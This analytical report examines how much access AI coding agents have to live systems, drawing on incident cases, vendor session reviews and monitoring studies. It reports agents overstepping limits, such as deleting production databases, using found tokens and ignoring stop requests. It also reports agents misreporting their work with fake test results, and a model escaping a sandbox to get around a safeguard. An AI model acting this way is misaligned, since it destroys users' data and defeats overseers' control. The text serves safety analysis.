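The vendor's scan counted leaked files and didn't measure what agents can reach. It missed files that developers didn't publish and credentials stored anywhere else, and it included test passwords that may have opened nothing important. But the scan shows that answering a permission prompt can leave a credential in the project folder, where a later session may find it.

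None of these audits shows how many agents can change live systems, and no representative survey has measured what share of agents, or of the organisations that use them, hold production credentials. Based on public comments and discussions with people in the field, NIST describes giving agents personal and work credentials as common, but it gives no percentage.

In a survey, many managers could honestly say they had not given agents production access even though their developers ran agents on laptops with saved cloud logins. A more useful survey would cover which credentials were available where the agents ran and what each one permitted, separating read access from the power to change or delete.

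### What official bodies recommend

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance from six government agencies. The agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the task ends. They also recommend checking permissions at each request, because a permission that was reasonable when the agent started may not be reasonable later.

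A separate identity is useful even if the agent has the same permissions as its user. If both share a login, the service's records can't show which of them deleted a file. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without locking out the user.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published further advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The centre called the advice interim and plans to replace it with formal guidance. DIGIT reports that the centre again recommended giving each agent a unique identity and only the permissions its task requires. It also warned that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox, and so advised several layers of isolation.

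NIST has been slower to reach detailed recommendations. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to set an agent's minimum access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which has a summary of those received but doesn't yet list a practice guide.

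The NIST project focuses on businesses, which have administrators and some control over their systems, and may cover agents that individuals use later. The joint guidance is also mainly for organisations, so a freelance developer with one laptop and a single cloud login has to work out alone how to apply it.

### The case for and against broad access

Under the joint guidance, organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If companies followed this strictly, they couldn't use agents for a lot of useful work. An agent with read-only access can't restart failed servers, change live databases or enlarge full disks. Failures are also hard to predict, so a role that an administrator wrote in advance may lack a permission the agent needs to fix one.

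Narrow roles also take work to maintain. Someone has to work out what each task requires, test the role, and update it when the systems change. If the role is too narrow, an unattended agent stops and the engineer finds the job unfinished in the morning. After a few such failures, she may give the agent her own login, which gives it more access than a somewhat broader role would have.

Some companies already connect agents widely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to core systems, including its customer records, support requests and data warehouse. Its platform engineering manager says standard workflows and monitoring give the company confidence in this arrangement. But these are customer stories on Anthropic's own website, and they don't report what permissions the agents had or how often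 something went wrong. They are therefore weak evidence that broad connections are safe, though they are good evidence that companies want them.

The same article also supports keeping access narrow. Gusto, which sells payroll and other business software, routes its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that limits their permissions. One of its engineers uses auto mode for most work, but when a session involves cloud infrastructure or live services, he turns it off and checks each tool call by hand because a mistake could be catastrophic. At Garner, the manager has also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

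Broad access is hardest to justify when an agent is only investigating a problem. The agent needs only read access to find out why the invoice export failed, and a read-only role is little extra work if the company can reuse it for similar investigations. A separate role could then grant write access for a single change, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for high-impact actions. Someone still has to approve that role, but they would make one decision about a specific change instead of answering dozens of prompts about individual commands.

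Broad access is easier to justify in a test account that has a spending limit and no connection to live systems. For a production account, the company would also need backups that the agent's credentials can't delete. Otherwise a single mistake could destroy both the data and its backups.

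## Reported accidents and the access behind them

Accident reports show what an agent did with its access in a particular session, unlike settings files and credential audits. Zhong and colleagues gathered the largest systematic collection, 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026.

### What the 290 reports contain

Most of the reports (205) are GitHub issues, where users describe problems to a product's developers. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37 and ten other harnesses for the remaining 95. A popular product with a public issue tracker will attract more complaints than an obscure one, so these counts don't show which products are safer.

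Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the remaining 290 reports, they classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They worked out the categories by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

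The table gives the consequences of the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that didn't contain the relevant information.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files wrongly 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project 42% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |
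| How did the agent respond? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, made false claims 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |

Agents often had a legitimate reason to work outside the project folder, since programs keep their settings elsewhere and developers work across several folders. In one report, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the tokens for every other server. A sandbox limited to the project folder could have prevented much of the harm outside it, but little of the other 58%.

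Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one per report. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make an informed decision. Guardrails failed in 147 reports. Shell commands escaped the limits on the harness's file tools in 77, command filters misclassified a command's effect in 52, and sandboxes didn't suit the work in 41.

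The harness contributed to 218 reports, about twice as many as user review, but it doesn't necessarily cause twice as many accidents. The 290 reports include the 83 weaknesses, and someone who reports a flaw in a command filter is by definition reporting a harness failure. Users may also leave out their own part. A developer who had turned off prompts has little reason to mention it in a complaint to the vendor, so automatic approval may have contributed to more than 80 reports.

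Those 80 reports are 28% of the 290, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode. We can't infer from these similar shares that turning off prompts hardly raises the risk, because the two figures cover different products and periods, and many of the reports describe a flaw rather than something that happened in an ordinary session.

The following five cases give more detail about the access involved. In each, it helps to know which boundary should have stopped the agent, what access the user had granted, which credential the agent could reach, what it did and what the user lost.

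### Replit's live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent from Replit, an online coding platform. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to stop making changes, and had repeated it to the agent eleven times in capital letters. A file in the project also forbade changes without explicit permission, according to Analytics India Magazine. But Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze. It also used one database for both testing and the live app and gave the agent direct access to it, so the agent didn't have to look for a credential. Lemkin had assumed that testing and the live app used separate databases, so he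 had never knowingly granted access to live data.

The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually, as Fortune (2025) reported. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, nevertheless lists the loss as permanent.

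Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate databases, easier recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. This protects live data more reliably than a better instruction would, because an agent that ignores a freeze would damage only test data unless someone had also given it access to the live database. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze.

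### The disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times later attributed a 13-hour outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let the agent make changes without oversight. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* notes that the Financial Times story relied on four unnamed sources, who described at least two such outages.

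Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, a spokesperson says in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. That prompt should have been one safeguard, and the engineer's role should have been another by limiting what any tool could do. But Amazon told the Financial Times, in text reposted on Hacker News, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder's summary also describes broad permissions and no requirement for a colleague to review the change. Amazon has since made that review mandatory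 for production access.

The two sides therefore agree that the access was too broad, and mainly disagree about whether to blame the agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but a person might not have chosen to delete the environment. The overly broad role made the deletion possible but may not fully explain why it happened. The public accounts don't show whether Kiro asked for and received approval or the engineer had turned the prompts off. They describe an interruption to service but no lost data.

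### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that some car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database with one request, which took nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The token it used came from a file unrelated to its task.

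PocketOS relied on the separation between staging and production, and on written rules against destructive actions. Crane also points to the guardrails Cursor advertises. He doesn't say whether Cursor was set to run commands without approval, so it is unclear how much freedom he deliberately gave the agent.

He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could delete a database. Railway's version, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, describes a long-lived API token with account scope, which gives access to everything in the customer's account.

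Crane claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", which is wrong about scope, since Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only a single workspace or project. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane still had a point, because the tokens Abdelwahab lists don't limit which operations are allowed within that workspace or project. A token for managing the live site's domains would need access to the live project, so even a narrow one might have allowed the deletion.

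Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API had no such delay and deleted the volume immediately. The volume's backups seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and now delays deletions made through the API as well. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He claims this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

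### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an agent that takes instructions by chat message. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected it to her main email inbox after it had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails.

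The public accounts mention no boundary except Yue's instruction. The agent had working access to the whole mailbox and could delete emails, even though her request needed only reading. TechBriefly explains that the larger inbox filled the model's context and triggered a summary of the earlier conversation that left out her instruction. The test inbox was too small for this problem to appear, so the agent's good behaviour there was weak evidence of how it would handle the same task with more data.

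OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent ignored Yue's rule. If TechBriefly is right, the agent no longer had the rule when it began deleting. But that wouldn't explain why it carried on when Yue told it to stop. Willison describes screenshots of her repeated attempts to stop the agent and of its plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

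It isn't clear how much she lost permanently. Mail services usually let people restore messages from the trash for a while, so she may have been able to get most of them back.

### The 48,218 deleted files

The largest file deletion among these cases has the weakest evidence. A developer called Craig described it in a Reddit post in September 2026 and later deleted the post, so the press coverage depends on his word alone. He had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well.

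The last job was to rebuild a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location, in this case Craig's live files. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says the script had a safeguard against following such links, but it didn't protect folders nested further down. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were live.

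The agent needed no token for this, because the files belonged to the user account it was running under. Its message to Craig began, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The script also destroyed the stored history he could have used to restore his work, and he admitted he had no proper backup elsewhere.

The articles don't specify which permission mode Craig used. Auto mode was the default on most individual plans by then, but its classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it may have been unable to detect that the folders led to live files. A permission prompt would have helped only if he had read the script carefully and remembered where the junctions pointed.

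### What would have limited the damage

| Case | What people relied on | What would probably have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A written freeze | A separate database for testing |
| AWS | Kiro's prompts and the engineer's role | A narrower role, or a colleague's review |
| PocketOS | Written rules and a staging environment | No live token on the machine, or delayed deletion |
| OpenClaw | One instruction in a chat | Read-only access to the mailbox |
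| 48,218 files | An instruction to use copies | A sandbox around the copies, or a remote backup |

Except at Amazon, people relied mainly on written instructions. Most of the remedies limit what the agent can reach or make its actions reversible, so they don't depend on it behaving better. They also have drawbacks. With read-only access, for example, Yue would have had to delete the messages herself.

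None of the public accounts describes a user who read a prompt for the destructive action and approved it, so these cases are stronger evidence of excessive access than of approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues' 31 reports of uninformative prompts are better evidence that prompts themselves fail.

### Isolation that existed only on paper

AI developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, which a third party ran, were misconfigured and could reach the internet. Anthropic had begun checking its records after OpenAI disclosed a different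 kind of failure, in which models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Since specialists can misjudge the isolation of a test designed to involve hacking, an ordinary developer's belief that a container is sealed is weak evidence that it is.

### What case reports can and can't show

The well-documented PocketOS accident shows that an agent running a leading model can find a forgotten token and delete a live database despite written rules against destructive actions. Railway could see from this one case that its API should delay deletions, without knowing how often such accidents happen.

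Case reports can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from or what share of accidents people report. Let *N* be the number of sessions, *p* the chance that a session includes an accident, and *q* the chance that an accident ends up in a collection of reports. The expected number of collected reports is then

*R* = *N* × *p* × *q*.

Zhong and colleagues supply only *R*, the 158 confirmed incidents. If there were a billion sessions and one accident in ten entered the collection, the accident rate would be about one in 630,000 sessions. If there were 100 million sessions and one accident in a thousand entered it, the rate would be about one in 630, a thousand times higher. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but nothing in the reports rules out either one.

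The same problem affects trends. More accidents became public in 2026 than in early 2024, but by then many more people were using agents, and journalists had become interested in the subject.

Selective reporting also distorts the percentages within a collection of accidents. A developer who loses ten minutes of work and restores it from version control probably won't write about it, but one whose home folder disappears may well. The shares of cases with harm outside the project (42%) and without full recovery (40%) may therefore be too high for accidents in general. The share of harm that users never noticed is probably too low, since they can't report it. Zhong and colleagues know about the unnoticed cases because security researchers reported them.

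Early reports can overstate the loss. Lemkin first wrote that he couldn't roll back the deletion, and Crane wrote that three months of bookings were gone, but both companies got their data back. Some users whose losses Zhong and colleagues count as permanent may also have recovered their files without updating their posts.

Users sometimes blame the wrong program. In March 2026 a developer complained that Claude Code kept destroying his uncommitted work. He later wrote on Hacker News that the cause was a tool he had built himself. Others who report accidents may never find the real cause. The story of the 48,218 files is detailed and plausible, but no outsider seems to have checked it.

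Anthropic's review of its evaluations is a rare case in which the total number of runs is known. The company searched 141,006 runs and found six that had reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to everyday coding, because the models had been told to attack something. Anthropic examined the records of all the runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, whether or not anyone had complained. This method is more useful than the rate, because a comparable review of ordinary sessions could measure how often accidents happen there.

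### Error or an aim of the agent's own

All five cases look like error. Each time, the destructive action was connected to the task, even if it was a terrible way to do it, and the agent gained nothing useful for any other purpose. The PocketOS case comes closest to deliberate circumvention, because the agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it. But it used the token to try to fix the problem it was working on and doesn't seem to have kept it for later. This was still serious overreach, and it would have been just as damaging if the agent had had a different goal.

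The 290 reports also mostly describe mistakes. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 to a wrong action by the model, including 76 in which it pursued the wrong goal and 50 in which it went beyond the scope of its task. Another 56 involve instructions that the model ignored or lost, and 21 involve prompt injection. These categories overlap. None covers an agent with its own aims, so such a case would have been given another label. This makes the absence of reported cases weaker evidence that none occurred.

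False statements are harder to dismiss. SaaStr accuses Replit's agent of trying to conceal the deletion, and Zhong and colleagues found false claims, such as invented test results, in 11% of cases where they knew the agent's response. Some of these statements may come from ignorance. SaaStr notes that Replit's agent had no access to the documentation on restoring data, which could explain why it wrongly said the data couldn't be restored. Fake test results are more worrying because they can hide a failure from the person supervising the work. But they don't require a lasting aim, since a model that has learned to produce results that look successful might invent them whenever a task goes badly.

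The agents' own explanations aren't good evidence that they had a motive or that they lacked one. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane treats his agent's list of broken rules as a confession. Both agents wrote these accounts after their users had challenged them, and a model can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation without having any reliable record of why it acted.

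The models in Anthropic's evaluations also seem to have acted in error, because they mistook real targets for simulated ones. However, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that each model behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real, so this mistake may not explain everything they did. OpenAI's case is harder to call a mistake because the models defeated a working barrier. According to an early account by Willison (2026), they were looking for the solutions to the test. If so, they were cheating at an assigned task rather than pursuing an unrelated aim.

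Public accidents are also unlikely to reveal an agent that hides its aims. Deleting a company's database in nine seconds attracts immediate attention and usually leads to tighter controls, so an agent with a long-term aim would have good reason to avoid such acts.

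## Reviews of real agent sessions

A company's records of its agents' sessions cover more than accident reports do, because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong and can reveal harm that nobody reported. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from reviews of such records, and university researchers have studied sessions that developers made public.

### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

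Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

The first scale measured how severe the harm was. A 0 meant a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the grader could distinguish an agent that deleted live records on request from one that deleted them on its own initiative.

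Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 sessions in each group, but with 100 in each, it would be about six sessions against two, which could easily be luck.

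Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all use. The pipeline flags sessions that look suspicious, so they should contain far more harm than ordinary ones. To find how often each mode led to serious harm overall, you would multiply its percentage by the share of its sessions that the pipeline flagged, which Anthropic doesn't give. The flag rates in this table are invented.

| Manual sessions flagged | Auto mode sessions flagged | Serious harm per 100,000 manual sessions | Serious harm per 100,000 auto mode sessions |
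|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63 | 24 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 63 | 62 |
| 1% | 4% | 63 | 96 |

Auto mode would lose its advantage if the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. There is no evidence that it did, but the rates could well differ. For example, if a blocked command was enough to flag a session, false alarms would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group and lower its percentage of sessions with harm without preventing any. All these estimates also leave out harm in sessions the pipeline never flagged.

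### Why the two groups of users may differ

In May and June, manual mode was still the default, so the manual group included beginners who had never changed a setting, while everyone in the auto mode group had chosen that mode.

The work probably differed too, because some people, like the Gusto engineer mentioned earlier, turn auto mode off when they work on live services. If many users do this, agents have more chances to damage a live system in manual sessions. Suppose 30% of manual sessions involve live systems and 10% of those cause serious harm, while 5% of auto mode sessions involve live systems and 20% of those cause serious harm. Serious harm would then occur in 3% of manual sessions and 1% of auto mode sessions, even though auto mode sessions on live systems were twice as likely to cause it.

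The comparison could also be biased against auto mode. Auto mode suits long tasks, and a long session gives an agent more chances to do damage. If auto mode sessions were typically longer, the percentages would understate its advantage per action.

It is also unclear whether anyone saw a prompt for the harmful actions in the manual sessions. Some of those actions may have run under a broad allow rule, which auto mode would have suspended. Suspending such rules would be a benefit of auto mode, but it wouldn't show that the classifier judges commands better than a person who reads them.

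The result does agree with Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands, so differences in the work couldn't explain the gap. Together, the two results make it unlikely that auto mode is more dangerous than routine prompting for typical work, though neither gives a reliable estimate of how much safer it is. The August change of default allows a better comparison because it moved many people into auto mode who hadn't chosen it.

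### Three near-misses inside Anthropic

Session records also contain harmful actions that a safeguard stopped, which leave no damage for anyone to report. Anthropic describes three that auto mode blocked in its own staff's sessions:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, the agent tried to kill processes in bulk across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of containers on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors running training jobs.
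- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

In each case the agent then found a safer way or checked with the user. All three look like overreach during ordinary work. The first two would have been hard to undo, since others can copy a public report within minutes and a training job may lose its progress. The third might have gone unnoticed for months because the user would have got the billing access they wanted, along with much broader access.

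Some agent misbehaviour at Anthropic happened without the classifier in place. The cases the company has published from its internal log include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Both resemble publicly reported accidents, but outsiders know about them only because Anthropic disclosed them.

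These cases can't show how often auto mode prevents harm. Anthropic chose the three near-misses for an announcement promoting the feature and didn't say how many blocks it chose them from or what the classifier let through in the same period.

The number of blocks wouldn't show whether the classifier prevents serious harm either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the launch version's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Most of Gusto's denials could therefore be false alarms, though some may have prevented serious harm.

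### Ratings of a million tool calls

For the February study that measured auto-approval in Claude Code, Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through its API, which customers use to build their own agents. Claude read each call in context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and judged what the action would do and who was supervising it.

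| Claude's judgment | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action appears irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A human appears to be involved in some way | 73% |

The first row amounts to about 8,000 calls, or one in 125. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 calls in a long session would take two irreversible actions on average, though some agents probably take many and most take none. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful. For example, most emails to customers are presumably intended.

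Readers can't tell from the three shares how many irreversible calls lacked supervision. People might have been involved in nearly all of them, because developers add approval steps where mistakes would be serious. But 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement, and all 8,000 irreversible calls could be among them. To settle this, Anthropic would have to report human involvement separately for the irreversible calls.

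Claude's judgments could also be wrong in either direction. The 73% is an upper bound, like the study's other figures for human involvement. But the 80% could be too low, because a customer may restrict an agent's credentials or review its work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

Claude also could not reliably tell live actions from tests. In the riskiest group of calls that Anthropic lists, Claude hid backdoors that steal API keys. These calls had an average risk of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, and Anthropic expects that many such calls were security evaluations. Deploying fixes to live web applications, a far more ordinary job, averaged 3.6.

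Sampling individual calls gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps. A coding agent that edits 50 files contributes 50 calls, while a customer-service agent that sends one email contributes one. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample. The share of agents that ever do something irreversible could therefore be much higher than 0.8%.

Anthropic also couldn't link API calls into sessions. Rating calls one at a time can easily miss harm from a series of innocent-looking steps, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example.

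### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a review in which OpenAI took real coding sessions from inside the company and had both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, redo the final turn. A simulator supplied any tool results that depended on systems outside the codebase, so the models couldn't damage anything. Another model then classified the new turns by type of misconduct and rated their severity from 0 to 4.

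The grader rated 0.01% of turns at level 3 for both models and none at level 4. The card doesn't define level 3, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI has since described it as conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. If one live turn in 10,000 were that bad, a company whose 1,000 developers each had 50 turns a day would have about five cases daily.

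GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than its predecessor in several categories, nearly always at low severity. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on the kinds of code changes it could make, and to act when the user had only asked a question. The first can be serious, because an agent that mistakes the user's files for its own may delete them while cleaning up.

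OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking or attempting actions nobody had asked for. It describes the absolute rates as low.

OpenAI's method lets it compare two models on the same sessions, which avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison of permission modes. But the results are predictions of how models would behave, not counts of what agents did to real systems. The simulated results were realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the original session was right only 52.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Still, grading only the final turn can miss problems that would have developed later in a session.

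### The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew

In the spring and summer of 2026, a small number of OpenAI staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access after the model behaved in ways its tests hadn't predicted.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark for training a small language model and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

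In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model deliberately worked around it. It said so openly, both to the user and in its reasoning.

In these cases, unlike the accidents in which an agent misjudged what a command would do, the model knew about a limit and got past it. It did so to complete its assigned task and didn't try to hide this. The cases also show that how much freedom an agent has in practice depends partly on the model. The sandbox's weakness hadn't mattered with earlier models because they gave up on submitting to GitHub without finding a way out.

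OpenAI restored limited access after it had trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, begun reviewing sessions as a whole, and given users more control. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

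- The model started a second copy of Codex in a less restricted mode than the job required.
- It explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to get into some that belonged to colleagues.
- It issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

The last case was harmless only because of the timeout. Anthropic counted an attempted mass kill among the dangerous actions it was glad to have stopped, although it would have affected thousands of pods rather than a single one. Two companies could easily give similar conduct different severity ratings, so their rates aren't comparable.

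OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This is more reassuring the more people used the model in that time, but OpenAI doesn't report usage. As a rule of thumb, if *n* sessions contain no incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. That would be 1% for 300 sessions and 0.01% for 30,000.

### Sessions that developers made public

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. They used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 38% of these the agent had broken a rule the developer had stated, in 23% it had misreported its own work, and in 10% it had gone beyond the task. An episode could fall into more than one category.

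The only harm in about 90% of the episodes was extra work for the developer or lost trust. Another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or at most one session in about 1,900, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work.

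This is the closest thing to an accident rate for ordinary coding, and it is fairly low. But Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents were safe by themselves, since developers often had to step in. Where the log showed how a problem ended, the agent had usually corrected it only after the developer objected. The study also leaves out harm that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment, so it might not count a leaked password.

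In command-line sessions, 49% of episodes involved a broken rule, compared with 32% in code editors. When agents did damage, the damage affected something outside the project 8% of the time in command-line sessions and 2% of the time in editors. People may give command-line agents larger jobs and wider access, so the interface itself may not be the cause.

Over a quarter of these sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection by Stanford researchers that has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. Developers join it by installing a tool that publishes their session logs. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that users objected to or interrupted the agent in 50% of turns, so these developers were attentive. They may have been more attentive than most people, and the researchers acknowledge that early adopters may not represent other users.

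### What depends on the reviewer and the sample

A model can read far more sessions than people can, but a few mistakes can distort its counts of rare events. Tang and colleagues discarded almost half of the episodes their model first extracted because the evidence didn't support them. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's severity grade matched the grade human experts agreed on only 64% of the time. If the model had missed hard-to-reverse damage in one of every 1,000 other episodes, the true count would be 27 instead of 11.

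OpenAI's grader did well on the kinds of misconduct described in its instructions. OpenAI had labelled 21 real sessions as level 3, and the grader rated them level 3 or higher in 97.6% of its readings. For kinds of misconduct that its instructions didn't describe, it rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases at level 3 or higher, though it rated nearly all of them at least level 2. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read sessions at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss an unfamiliar kind of harm even when the grader had flagged a problem. OpenAI says it is working on ways to bring such cases to their attention.

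A company that reviews its own agents' sessions decides which sessions to examine, what counts as severe and which results to publish. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) points out that independent researchers can't use the companies' internal session data, and that many models that anyone can download and run have no such monitoring. OpenAI did publish results that made its newer models look worse, which gives some reason to trust it, but outsiders can't check whether a different grader would have found more problems.

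The sample also includes only accounts that consented to Anthropic using their data. Companies with sensitive code are probably less likely to consent, and their agents may have access to the most valuable systems. The 6.3% and 2.4% could therefore leave out some of the worst accidents, or overstate the danger if those companies restrict their agents more carefully.

Researchers can avoid relying on volunteers by collecting records that are already public. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, including failed sessions, and developers didn't have to opt in. Researchers could search these sessions for harm, including harm that no one had objected to. But the sessions all come from cloud agents working in popular public repositories, so they would reveal little about an agent on a developer's laptop with a saved login to a company's database.

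## How much opportunity this adds up to

An agent has a full opportunity to do harm when five conditions hold in the same session:

- it can reach something valuable
- nothing checks the action before it runs
- it has the skill to carry the action out
- it can tell that no check will come
- nobody would notice soon afterwards

An error doesn't require all five conditions. An agent can empty a live database by mistake without knowing whether anyone is watching. The last two conditions matter mainly for an agent with aims of its own.

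### The evidence on each condition

The evidence shows that agents often inherit live logins from their users, but it doesn't show in what share of sessions this happens. Many sessions started in bypass mode, and users approved nearly every prompt they saw, but we don't know how many of those sessions ran in a container with nothing valuable inside.

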